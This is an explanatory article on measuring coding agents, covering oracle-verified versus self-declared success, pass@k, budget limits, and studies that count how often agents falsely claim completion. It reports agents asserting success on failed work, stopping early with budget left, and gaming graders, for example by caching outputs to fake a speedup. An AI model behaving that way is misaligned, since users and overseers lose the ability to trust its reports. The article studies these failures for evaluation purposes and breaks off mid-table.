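# Measuring coding agents that can declare themselves finished: oracle-verified success and pass rate under a fixed budget

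## How a coding-agent run ends and how it is scored

A coding agent is a large language model that can use tools to work on software by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the output until it declares the task finished or something stops it. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are commercial examples. Researchers compare agents by running them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and publishing the share that each agent solves.

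A coding agent's success rate depends on who decides that an attempt has succeeded. An agent usually announces that it has finished, but the announcement is often false, so evaluators run their own check. The rate also depends on how much money, time or computation the agent may use before the evaluator cuts it off. Either factor can change the measured success rate without any change in what the agent can do.

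### What happens in a run

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, starting from the first instruction. The model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness (many papers say "scaffold") carries out the model's commands, passes back the results, enforces limits and ends the run. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the model in the company's own agent keeps calling tools until it writes a message to the user instead.

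*A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares a coding agent's work to that of a human programmer, who analyses the requirements, writes code, runs tests, diagnoses the errors and fixes them. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and well-documented example, a harness from Princeton that was run with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problem reports ("issues") from Python projects on GitHub. In the runs that solved their task, the agent started by either writing a small script to reproduce the bug or searching the repository, the project's collection of files, for the code at fault. From the fifth turn on it mostly alternated between editing and running Python, and submissions began at about the tenth turn. The agent submits a patch, which is a list of changes to the repository.

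A score reflects both the model and its harness. In the Epoch AI report *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) cite a rise in Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2% when a custom harness replaced the ordinary one.

### Tests the agent can see and tests it cannot

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Brand and Denain examined, consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators screened. For each task, the agent receives the issue text and the repository from before the human fix. The evaluator withholds that fix and two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed, while "pass-to-pass" tests passed before the fix and should still pass after it. After the run, the evaluator applies the agent's patch and runs both groups.

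An oracle is an independent check whose result determines whether the evaluation counts a run as a success. For code, the oracle is usually a set of hidden tests. These tests can pass faulty work or fail sound work, but the evaluation still uses their results as the score.

During the run the agent has to rely on other evidence, such as any public tests and the tests it writes itself. Neither is a reliable substitute for the oracle. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that keep building on their own code, describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, wrote a layout engine for web pages. The engine passed every public test but got the size of "floats" (boxes that text flows around) wrong. The public tests included 2 on float layout, compared with 22 in the hidden tests. If the agent has misread the specification, the tests it writes will also contain the same misreading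 and will pass.

An agent's own tests can be a weak basis for deciding whether to stop. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a project in stages, compares 161 groups of results. Each group comes from a single stage of a single task in which some agents finished with their own tests passing and others with them failing. The average pass rate on the hidden fail-to-pass tests was 52.9% where the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% where they failed.

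### The budget

The budget is the most that a run may consume. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can limit a run's clock time, working time, messages, model calls, cost and tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write (*Setting Limits*, Inspect manual).

A clock-time limit includes the minutes an agent spends waiting for an overloaded model to respond, while a working-time limit excludes them. A token limit may cover everything the model reads and writes, or only what it writes. Because the model rereads the growing conversation at each step, a long run can reach a limit on all tokens well before it would reach an output limit of the same size. A budget of 500,000 tokens is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator states which tokens count.

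### Four ways for a run to end

A run can end when the agent reports that it has completed the task or that it could not, when the budget runs out, or when the harness fails.

An agent's report of completion can be as little as a marker or a closing message. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a developer's notes on a small harness, lists two conditions that end a run: "Submitted", when a command's output begins with an agreed marker, and "LimitsExceeded", when the run reaches its cost or step limit. The notes describe "Submitted" as successful completion, but the harness has detected only the marker. In Codex, the agent reports completion with a closing message. OpenAI says this message signals that the work is complete from the agent's side, but that it may also be a follow-up question to the user. In a benchmark with no user to answer, a question ends the run without the agent saying whether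 the task is done.

To count how often agents report failure, evaluators must either give them a way to report it or read what they write at the end. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), an experiment on how coding agents end their runs, provides one command to declare the task complete and another to escalate to a human. Its harness also stops any run after 80 steps or three consecutive text-only replies. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, has the agent end with a yes-or-no claim of success and compares the claim with an independent verifier's result. When agents end with free prose, someone has to classify it, and *Multi-step SWE* labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports for this purpose. Free prose is harder to classify than a yes or no because an agent can list failing checks and still stop.

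A run that hits its limit often contains no report. *CodeActionBench* made 75 attempts with each of three configurations, and 3, 12 and 21 of these ended without an explicit claim, partly because of budget limits. The benchmark counts these attempts separately, which seems right because an agent that makes no claim hasn't misjudged its work.

Evaluators differ in how they treat the unfinished work of a run that reaches a limit. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task, and when a run went over, the harness automatically submitted the edits made so far. *SWE-smith* (2025), a project that produces training data for software agents, likewise describes a harness that tries to extract a patch after a step or cost limit. Inspect also scores a run that reaches a limit, but AISI warns that the verdict is nearly always "incorrect". Much of this difference is probably due to the kind of task. In the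 example in Inspect's manual, the agent must state the answer to a security puzzle, and an interrupted run usually hasn't stated one. In a bug-fixing task, the patch may already work while the agent is still checking it.

Harness failures include crashes, broken environments and messages that the harness cannot parse. *SWE-smith* classifies these separately from submissions and budget stops, and has another category for runs that overflow the context window, the most text that the model can take in at once. Harness failures can be hard to distinguish from the agent's own failures. Brand and Denain found that some models were often unable to call the available tools, which made the run fail, and this could be the fault of the model or the harness. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, adjusted its time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0 and had fewer timeouts and errors.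 Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model and overlong outputs.

These failures are common enough to distort comparisons. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), machine configuration can change a coding score by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. AISI notes that when bugs interfere with a run, the pass rate alone may understate what the agent can do. Counting such runs as ordinary failures lowers the agent's score because of faults in the equipment. Excluding them can inflate the score, since long and difficult tasks may well crash more often and so be excluded more often.

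### The score usually ignores the report

However the run ends, a benchmark normally grades the work and ignores what the agent said about it. Yang and colleagues define their main metric as the proportion of tasks for which all tests pass after the evaluator applies the patch. SWE-agent solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks. It submitted before the budget ran out on 93.0% of the solved tasks, compared with 69.0% of all tasks. So on about 20 of the solved tasks, the money ran out before the agent had submitted anything.

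Runs are graded this way because an agent can claim success without achieving it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building evaluations, separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. If an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. But this method gives zero both to a run that ends in a confident false claim and to one that ends with an admission of failure, and that difference matters to anyone who has to rely on the agent.

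### Pass@1 and pass@k

The basic score is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves when it runs once on each. It is noisy because the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. Pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they picked for each task, so a reported gain of two or three points may be due to chance. Averaging over several runs per task reduces the noise and estimates the same quantity.

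Pass@k is more generous: it counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs passes. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 by making k attempts and looking for a success, which gives an unstable estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed making a larger number of attempts, n, counting the c attempts that pass, and computing for each task

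pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

Suppose an agent makes five runs at a task and two pass. There are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of runs, and in C(3, 2) = 3 of them both runs fail, so the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For pass@1, the same formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, which is the share of runs that passed.

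Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@2 from that 0.4 as 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 is biased. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each run, so its true pass@2 is 0.75, and the evaluator makes only two runs. This shortcut gives 0 if both runs fail (25% of the time), 0.75 if one passes (50%), and 1 if both pass (25%). Its average is 0.625, which is too low. The formula with combinations gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same three cases, and its average is exactly 0.75.

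Pass@k depends on having some way to recognise a passing attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of taking the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that knows the tests. In their experiments, Codex-S, a 2021 model for writing short Python functions (not the present-day agent called Codex), solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100 samples when the tests were used to choose among them. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%, so most of the gain from extra samples depended on using the tests.

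In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects that a large enough k makes anything look good. For example, a twenty-sided die that must land on one particular number succeeds 5% of the time but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks where the evaluator is reliable and no human has to sort through the attempts. Where every attempt matters, Anthropic points to pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that passes 75% of the time passes three times in a row about 42% of the time.

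The k in pass@k gives the number of attempts but not their total cost. With a budget of $10 per run, pass@10 can cost up to $100 per task. A pass rate under a fixed budget, often written pass@budget, limits spending instead of the number of attempts. It has several versions, which can give different results for the same runs.

### An invented example: Agent A

Agent A is a hypothetical agent with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It makes 100 runs with a budget of $10 each. The harness never fails, and when a run uses up its budget, the harness sends the existing edits to the oracle, as SWE-agent's did.

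| How the run ends | Runs | Work passes the oracle | Work fails the oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent reports completion | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Agent reports that it could not finish | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Budget runs out | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| All runs | 100 | 47 | 53 |

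## Self-declared success and oracle-verified success

Agent A reported completion in 70 of its 100 runs, so its self-declared success rate is 70%. The oracle passed the final work of 47 runs, whether or not the agent had reported completion, so the oracle-verified success rate is 47%. Only 40 runs were successes by both measures. The other 7 passing runs came without a report of completion, so the 23-point gap between the rates understates how often the two measures give different results for the same run.

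### Crossing the report with the verdict

When the agent does report on its own work, the run falls into one of four groups:

| | Oracle passes the work | Oracle fails the work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent reports completion | Correct claim: 40 | False completion: 30 |
| Agent reports that it could not finish | Unclaimed success: 2 | Acknowledged failure: 8 |

These groups cover 80 of Agent A's runs. The other 20 reached the budget before the agent reported anything. Of these, 5 pass the oracle and 15 fail.

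The runs without a report don't belong in either row, because the agent never declared success or failure. If an evaluator counted the 15 failing runs as false completions, Agent A's total would rise from 30 to 45, and a smaller budget would make the agent look more overconfident. Counting them as acknowledged failures would be just as wrong, because the agent didn't acknowledge them.

Runs that end without the agent declaring itself finished belong in any total that covers all runs. *Knowing When to Stop* plots the share of runs that the agent has ended within a given number of steps after seeing certain evidence. Runs that hit the step limit count in the denominator but not the numerator. This is reasonable for measuring how many runs the agent ends, but it doesn't mean that the agent made a false report in the runs it didn't end.

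### Three percentages for the same 30 runs

Every rate in this table comes from the same counts. A "claim" here means a report of completion.

| Rate | Formula | Agent A |
|---|---|---:|
| Self-declared success | claims / runs | 70/100 = 70% |
| Oracle-verified success | passing runs / runs | 47/100 = 47% |
| Declared and verified | correct claims / runs | 40/100 = 40% |
| Claim precision | correct claims / claims | 40/70 = 57% |
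| False completions as a share of runs | false completions / runs | 30/100 = 30% |
| False completions as a share of claims | false completions / claims | 30/70 = 43% |
| False completions as a share of failures | false completions / failing runs | 30/53 = 57% |

The figure 57% appears twice by coincidence. Claim precision and the share of claims that are false always add up to 100%, but neither has a fixed relation to the share of failures.

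The three denominators suit different questions. The share of runs is the right measure for someone who gives an agent a hundred tasks and wants to know how many bad results will come back labelled as good. The share of claims is the right measure for someone who has just been told that the work is complete. The share of failures measures how often the agent claims success when it has failed, which is useful for studying the agent's judgement but can badly mislead anyone choosing between agents.

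Suppose Agent B passes 95 of 100 tasks and claims success on all 100, while Agent C passes 20, claims success on those and on half of its 80 failures, and reports the other half as failures. B's false completions are 5% of its runs, 5% of its claims and 100% of its failures. C's are 40% of its runs, 67% of its claims and 50% of its failures. C looks twice as good as B when false completions are measured as a share of failures, although a claim from B is far more likely to be true.

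Published figures can differ just as widely. *RUIBench* (2026) has Claude Code and Codex operate simulated robots by calling tools and writing programs, and an independent scorer grades the result. Claude Code claimed completion in 94.6% of episodes, and 26.0% of those claims were false. Multiplying these rates gives false claims in about 25% of all episodes. Of its failed episodes, 82.1% ended in a claim. The same false claims can therefore be reported as 25% of all episodes, 26% of claims or 82% of failed episodes. For Codex the corresponding figures are about 20%, 22% and 71%.

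### What recent papers call these things

*RUIBench* calls failed episodes that end in a claim "illusory completion". Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls the same mismatch "false success" and measures it as a share of failures, but with two different denominators. For customer-service conversations, the denominator is every failed conversation, including those with an ambiguous closing message. For AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database, and the denominator excludes failed runs with no such entry. Applied to Agent A's figures, the first method gives 30/53 (57%) and the second gives 30/38 (79%).

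*CodeActionBench* uses "overclaim" for a claim of success on a failed attempt and "underclaim" for a report of failure on a successful one. It reports overclaims as a share of failed attempts and underclaims as a share of successful attempts.

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, define a narrower quantity. They asked four models to write code that builds mechanical parts, such as a flange or a stepped shaft, from written specifications. There were 13 tasks and three attempts per model at each, making 156 attempts for each way of running the agent. Software measured the finished part and compared it with the specification. The two rates they define are

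silent-failure rate = Pr(valid solid, and agent reports DONE, and at least one check fails)

claim precision = Pr(all checks pass | agent reports DONE)

The bar in the second formula means "given that", so the second formula is the claim precision in the table above. The first formula is a share of all attempts. The valid-solid condition excludes attempts whose code crashed or produced no usable shape, which a user would notice without measuring anything.

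When the models had one try and no feedback, they reported DONE in 153 of 156 attempts. Of those 153 parts, 98 were correct, for a claim precision of 64.1%. The other 55 were false completions, or 35% of all attempts. The silent-failure rate is much lower, at 14.1% (22 of 156), because it excludes the 33 false completions that yielded no valid solid.

| Name in the paper | What it counts | Divided by | Agent A |
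|---|---|---|---:|
| False success, customer service (Advani) | False completions | All failures | 57% |
| False success, AppWorld (Advani) | False completions | Failures with a stated result | 79% |
| Illusory completion (*RUIBench*) | False completions | All failures | 57% |
| Overclaim (*CodeActionBench*) | False completions | All failures | 57% |
| Underclaim (*CodeActionBench*) | Unclaimed successes | All passing runs | 4% |
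| Silent-failure rate (Rodrigues and colleagues) | False completions with a valid solid | All runs | At most 30% |
| Claim precision (Rodrigues and colleagues) | Correct claims | All claims | 57% |

### Precision depends on how often the agent claims

Rodrigues and colleagues also ran the models in a loop. The harness built each version of the part, returned its measurements without indicating whether they were correct, and did not accept DONE until the agent had seen the measurements of its final version. Claim precision rose to 96.0%, and silent failures fell to 3.2% of attempts. Success rose from 64.1% to 77.6%.

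To find out whether the measurements or the rule about DONE had made the difference, they repeated the loop with the same measurements but let the agent submit new code and claim completion in the same message. Precision dropped to 67.6%, and there were 14 silent failures, compared with 5 under the stricter rule. This is fairly good evidence that the rule mattered, but the comparison isn't perfectly clean. For two of the four models, the runs under the looser rule took place three months after their other runs. The difference in silent failures is also marginal by itself (p = 0.056).

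In a third arrangement, one model acted as planner, coder and checker, and the checker decided whether to claim completion. Claim precision was 95.5%, almost the same as in the strict loop. But this arrangement claimed completion in only 57.1% of attempts, compared with 80.8% for the strict loop, and the checker withheld the claim on 11 correct parts. An agent can reach high claim precision by claiming only its easiest successes, so claim precision means little without the claim rate.

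All of these rates also depend on the oracle. When the researchers made their checks stricter and regraded 519 stored attempts, 18 verdicts changed from pass to fail, which exposed 17 silent failures that the old checks had missed. The oracle also erred in the other direction. In the main comparison, 13 of the 31 silent failures came from a single L-shaped bracket whose specification had two reasonable readings, so a false completion can reflect a reasonable reading that differs from the oracle's.

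### Claims and missing claims in CodeActionBench

*CodeActionBench* uses yes-or-no claims of success. It tells the agent to end an attempt when the agent has completed the task or cannot proceed, so the agent can stop without claiming success. It covers nine combinations of model and harness, with 75 attempts each. The table gives the three strongest combinations and the total for all nine.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | All nine |
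|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct claim of success | 54 | 36 | 30 | 173 |
| False completion (overclaim) | 3 | 13 | 11 | 74 |
| Unclaimed success (underclaim) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Acknowledged failure | 14 | 14 | 12 | 72 |
| No claim, work passes | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| No claim, work fails | 3 | 11 | 18 | 345 |
| Attempts | 75 | 75 | 75 | 675 |

Over all nine, the agents claimed success 247 times and were right 173 times, a claim precision of 70%. The 74 overclaims are 11% of attempts, 30% of claims and 15% of failures. The share of failures is low because 345 of the 491 failures ended without a verdict from the agent. In the 146 failures where the agent gave a verdict, it claimed success 74 times, or 51%.

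Missing claims also distort the comparison between the two Opus configurations. Overclaims make up 34% of failures with the reference harness and 27% with Claude Code. Claude Code's share is lower because more of its attempts ran into a limit and ended without a claim, not because the model was more honest. Among failures with a claim, the shares are 13 of 27 and 11 of 23, both 48%. Overclaims are also a nearly equal share of claims, at 26.5% and 26.8%.

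The benchmark also reports how many attempts end with a correct claim of success or failure. This score depends on both whether the agent makes a claim before its budget runs out and whether the claim is right. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4 out of 75. It made no claim in 70 attempts, 69 of which ended at a budget limit, and four of its five claims were correct. Its score is low mainly because it usually ran out of budget before making a claim, and five claims are too few to tell whether it judges its own work well.

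### Premature stopping, lying and gaming the tests

A premature stop is a failing run that the agent chooses to end with budget left, regardless of what it reports. If Agent A had budget left each time, its 30 false completions and 8 acknowledged failures are all premature stops, for a total of 38. If the agent reported every outcome honestly, the 30 false completions would become acknowledged failures, but it would still stop early 38 times and its success rate would still be 47%. A fix for false reporting may not fix early stopping, or vice versa, though the two often occur together. *Multi-step SWE* finds that failing agents often stop early and report success.

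Lying is harder to establish, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A failed hidden test doesn't show what the agent believed, because the agent never saw the test. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added code to set up a database and told the user that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every command, because each one began with a comment. This looks like an ordinary mistake, since the agent discovered the problem only after the user saw the same errors again and complained.

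The agent's own records are better evidence than the oracle of whether its report is accurate. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each report with what the agent did and saw before writing it, and they note that a report on successful work can be inaccurate and a report on unfinished work accurate. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, likewise counts a report as unsupported only if the records contradict it. In one case, Qwen3.6 described a web-research agent it had built as complete and validated, with every citation resolving, although a judge had told it one round earlier that there were no matching citations.

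An agent that reports success despite having evidence of failure isn't necessarily lying, since a model can fail to use information it has. *RUIBench* gave a fresh judge only the final camera images that the robot-controlling agent had already received. The judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model as the agent. But the agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex), which seems more consistent with carelessness than with deceit. An evaluator would need further evidence to call a false completion a lie, such as reasoning in which the agent states that the work has failed and decides to report success anyway.

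Gaming the tests means getting the oracle to pass work that doesn't do what the task intended. When this succeeds, the run is counted as a correct claim, so counting false completions won't reveal it. *Multi-step SWE* reports several ways to game early versions of its own graders, found by deliberately attacking them. In a task about speeding up encryption code, a program could store its outputs and return them when the same inputs recurred. It measured as 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls such results "unearned passes". If an agent writes code just to pass the public tests and reports completion, but the code fails the hidden tests, the gaming has failed and the run is a false completion.

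### Three hard cases

When an agent writes "done, but two tests fail", the classification depends on what the two tests are. If they were already failing before the agent started and are unrelated to the task, the work may still pass the oracle, which would make the claim correct. If they show that the task is unfinished, the agent has claimed completion while disclosing evidence against it. Rodrigues and colleagues record such a case, in which a model made a bushing whose hole stopped halfway through. Its final reply included the fact that the hole was half the required length, but still ended with DONE, at a stated confidence of 0.60. They count this as a silent failure, although a user who read the whole reply would have known about the defect.

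Researchers who work from free prose have to make a similar choice. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, counts a Codex run as an over-claim because the agent begins its message by saying that both functions are implemented, even though it then says that its own tests fail because a package is missing. The comparison provisionally flagged 15 over-claims and overturned two on re-reading. Advani's rules for customer-service messages label a closing message ambiguous if it matches both the success phrases and the failure phrases, or neither. About a fifth of the failed conversations were ambiguous.

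The most practical rule is probably to classify each run by the agent's explicit verdict, if the harness collects one, and to record separately whether the agent's report disclosed the defect. If the agent reports "Done, but two tests fail" and the work fails the oracle's check, the run counts as a false completion with disclosure. Grouping it with confident false reports would lose information that matters a great deal to the report's reader.

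An unclaimed success occurs when the agent finishes correctly but reports failure. It counts towards oracle-verified success but not self-declared success, and it doesn't affect claim precision. *CodeActionBench* found only 2 in 675 attempts, but the checker in *Done Is Not Correct* held back 11 correct parts, which shows that a cautious setup can produce many more. The user may then throw away good work or pay for another attempt.

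**The harness offers no exit except "submit".** Submitting is then not a claim of success, because an agent that knows it has failed must use the same command as one that believes it has succeeded. Suppose Agent A had used such a harness and submitted in all 80 runs that it ended itself. An evaluator who treated each submission as a claim would report a self-declared success rate of 80%, a claim precision of 42/80, or 53%, and 38 false completions. In eight of those 38 runs, the agent would have admitted failure if the harness had offered a way to do so.

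Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, give agents a series of requests on one codebase and call a submission a "silent miss" if it fails the current request's hidden tests. The agent is supposed to submit once it believes it has met the specification, so many silent misses are probably false completions. But the definition doesn't require the agent to claim success, so it would also include a failing submission from an agent that wrote "this is incomplete".

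The same problem arises when a harness has a field for the result but the agent always enters the same value. Advani dropped two agent designs from the AppWorld analysis because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. When an agent submits on nearly every trial, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises scoring verified results separately from submissions and including tasks that test whether the agent can abstain.

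## How often agents wrongly report completion, and why

On difficult benchmarks, agents claim success in a third to more than four-fifths of their failed runs. Researchers who examined transcripts of real coding sessions found severe overselling in only about 2% of them, but that figure isn't comparable because it counts only severe cases and is a share of all the sessions examined, not just the failed ones.

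### How failing runs end

The most detailed evidence comes from *Multi-step SWE*, which has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase. In one task, the agent must write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language and then upgrade it, one release at a time, to version 5.5. Each step has its own hidden tests and a time limit of two to four hours, and starts from the code the agent left at the previous step. Nine models attempted each task four times, for a total of about 20,000 step attempts, of which about 35% passed.

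To label the sample of 2,157 final reports, the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't know which model had written each report or whether the step had passed. The failed steps divide as follows:

| What the agent reports at the end | Share of failed steps |
|---|---:|
| The step is complete, with no shortcoming named | 52% |
| A specific failing check, missing feature or other open problem | 26% |
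| The time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

A second classification of 209 attempts gave the same label 94.5% of the time, which shows that the labels are consistent but not that they are correct. Opus 5.5 was also one of the nine models, so it classified some of its own reports.

The 52% is a lower bound on false completions, because an agent that writes "done, but two tests fail" falls in the second row even though it claimed completion. If every report in that row included such a claim, the share would be 78%, so the true figure is between 52% and 78%.

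Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, though Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro used up the time in 39% and 24% of theirs. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of its time and left 77 to 93 minutes unused. Even the agents that named an open problem had a median of 66 minutes left when they stopped. Most of the failures were therefore premature stops. However, when the same model both passed and failed the same step, its failed sessions lasted about as long as its successful ones.

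Opus 5.5 disclosed gaps in its work in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%. But the two Claude models also stopped with time left, so although they disclosed unfinished work more often, they were no more likely to finish it.

Some false completions involve working code that is too slow to pass. About a fifth of the steps ask the agent to make part of a software library faster, and they pass only if the new code runs faster than a reference solution. In 88.2% of the speed steps that failed, the code gave correct output but missed the speed target. An agent that reports such a step complete is wrong by the benchmark's standard, but it has usually still made the code faster.

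Agents also ended most of their failed runs themselves in *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different kind of task. It gave five models 51 tasks, each with a research paper, its code and a fresh cloud machine, and asked them to get the code running within a time limit of 10 to 60 minutes. The agent had to leave a file on the machine that gave the result as SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED. A hidden verifier then ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments.

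Of the 255 runs, 181 failed. The agent ended 102 of these itself, reporting SUCCESS in 60 and PARTIAL in 32. The other 79 reached a time or step limit.

| Model | Failed runs | Failures the agent ended | Of those, reported as SUCCESS | Passing runs the agent ended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25 | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 37 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
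| Grok-4.20 | 45 | 28 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 47 | 42 | 17 | 3 |
| All | 181 | 102 | 60 | 59 |

The three stronger models reported SUCCESS in every failed run that they ended themselves, while the two weaker ones often reported that the work was only partly done. In *Multi-step SWE*, by contrast, the two strongest models disclosed the most.

The agent's instructions probably explain some of these claims. They were to confirm the setup with a simple test, such as a small demo, not to run the paper's full experiments, and to finish as soon as the setup was done. An agent that ran a small demo, saw it work and reported SUCCESS had done much of what it was told to do, even if its setup then failed the verifier's more demanding test.

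### How much a claim of completion is worth

How far a user can trust a claim also depends on how often the agent makes the same claim when it has succeeded.

In *Multi-step SWE*, agents reported completion without naming a shortcoming (a "clean claim") in 73% of passed steps and 52% of failed ones. Out of 1,000 typical steps, about 350 pass, so agents make clean claims on about 256 passed steps and 338 failed ones. About 43% of those 594 clean claims are therefore correct.

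The likelihood ratio gives the same answer and makes it easier to compare studies. It is the probability of the claim when the work passes, divided by the probability of the claim when the work fails:

likelihood ratio = 0.73 / 0.52 = 1.4

Multiplying the odds of a pass by this ratio gives the odds after the user has read the claim:

odds before the claim = 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54

odds after the claim = 0.54 × 1.4 = 0.76

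probability after the claim = 0.76 / (1 + 0.76) = 43%

A ratio of 1 would mean that the claim carried no information. At a ratio of 1.4, the claim raises the chance of a pass from 35% to 43%. When there is no clean claim, the ratio is 0.27/0.48, or 0.56, and the chance falls to 23%. The agent's report is therefore some evidence of whether the code passes, but a user deciding whether to merge the code would still need to check it in either case.

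The published figures allow the same calculation for three of the models:

| Model | Steps that pass | Steps that pass after a clean claim | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 74% | 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 62% | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 18% | 1.4 |
| All nine models | 35% | 43% | 1.4 |

A clean claim from Opus 5.5 is correct about four times as often as one from Grok 4.7, mostly because Opus passes more steps. Even with Grok's likelihood ratio of 1.4, Opus's claims would be correct about 64% of the time. The accuracy of claims on other tasks will therefore depend on how often the agent passes them. On easy tasks where an agent passes 90% of the time, a claim with a ratio of 1.4 would be correct about 93% of the time. The agent would seem trustworthy, even though its claims would be no better at distinguishing passes from failures.

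In Wang and colleagues' runs, at most about half of the SUCCESS reports were correct. The agents ended 59 passing runs and labelled one of them PARTIAL, so at most 58 SUCCESS reports were correct, while 60 were false. The PARTIAL label was much more reliable, since 32 of the 33 runs that received it failed.

The least favourable result comes from Turing, a company that sells data for training and evaluating AI models. Park (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, analysed 3,600 trials on the 45 hardest tasks that Turing built for the third version of Terminal-Bench. Ten combinations of model and harness attempted each task eight times. After excluding failures caused by the harness or the verifier, Park attributed 2,980 failures to the agent.

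| What the agent did | Passing trials | Failing trials |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ran a command to check its work | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Asserted success | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| Hedged or pointed out a gap | 7.1% | 3.7% |

The likelihood ratio for an assertion of success is 0.806/0.843, or 0.96, which suggests that a claim carried almost no information in these trials. A claim made it very slightly less likely that the agent had succeeded, but the 3.7-point gap could easily be chance, since at most 620 trials passed and they came from only 45 tasks.

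The result may also not hold on ordinary tasks. Turing picked the tasks for their difficulty and had reviewed each one for a particular trap, which an agent can fall into without noticing. The table also pools ten configurations of very different ability. If the weaker ones claim success more readily, the pooled figures will differ from those for any single agent. Turing also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it offers to supply data that addresses such failures. These concerns don't make the counts wrong, but independent replication would be useful.

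### Customer-service agents and older coding agents

Advani measured false success in two quite different sets of runs. The more recent set covers eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in a customer-service simulation called tau2-bench. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and the benchmark compares the final records with the correct ones. The agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent's closing message claimed success, judging by its wording. A human annotator agreed with the wording-based labels in 91.5% of the 200 checked cases.

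The rate varies widely between models. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in these cases it tended to reason that an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

The type of customer service mattered just as much. The share was 45% for airlines and 47% for retail but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could also inspect the state of the system. Agents may be less likely to falsely claim a fix when the customer can check it. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecoms was the only setting where the customer could do so and it may differ in other ways.

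The other set comes from AppWorld. Its tasks are closer to software work, because the agents write code, but the models are much older: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. The agents entered "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%. Advani excluded another 1,042 runs of the two agent designs in the analysis, which had no recorded result. If all of those runs failed without a claim of success, the share would drop to 49%.

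In the same counts, agents were far more reliable when they reported failure than when they reported success, as with the PARTIAL reports in *DeployBench*. Across the two designs, agents entered "success" 2,014 times, but 1,425 of those entries were false, so only 29% were correct. All 454 "fail" entries were correct.

Put side by side, the benchmark studies look like this:

| Runs | Failures with a claim of success | Claims that were correct | Likelihood ratio of a claim |
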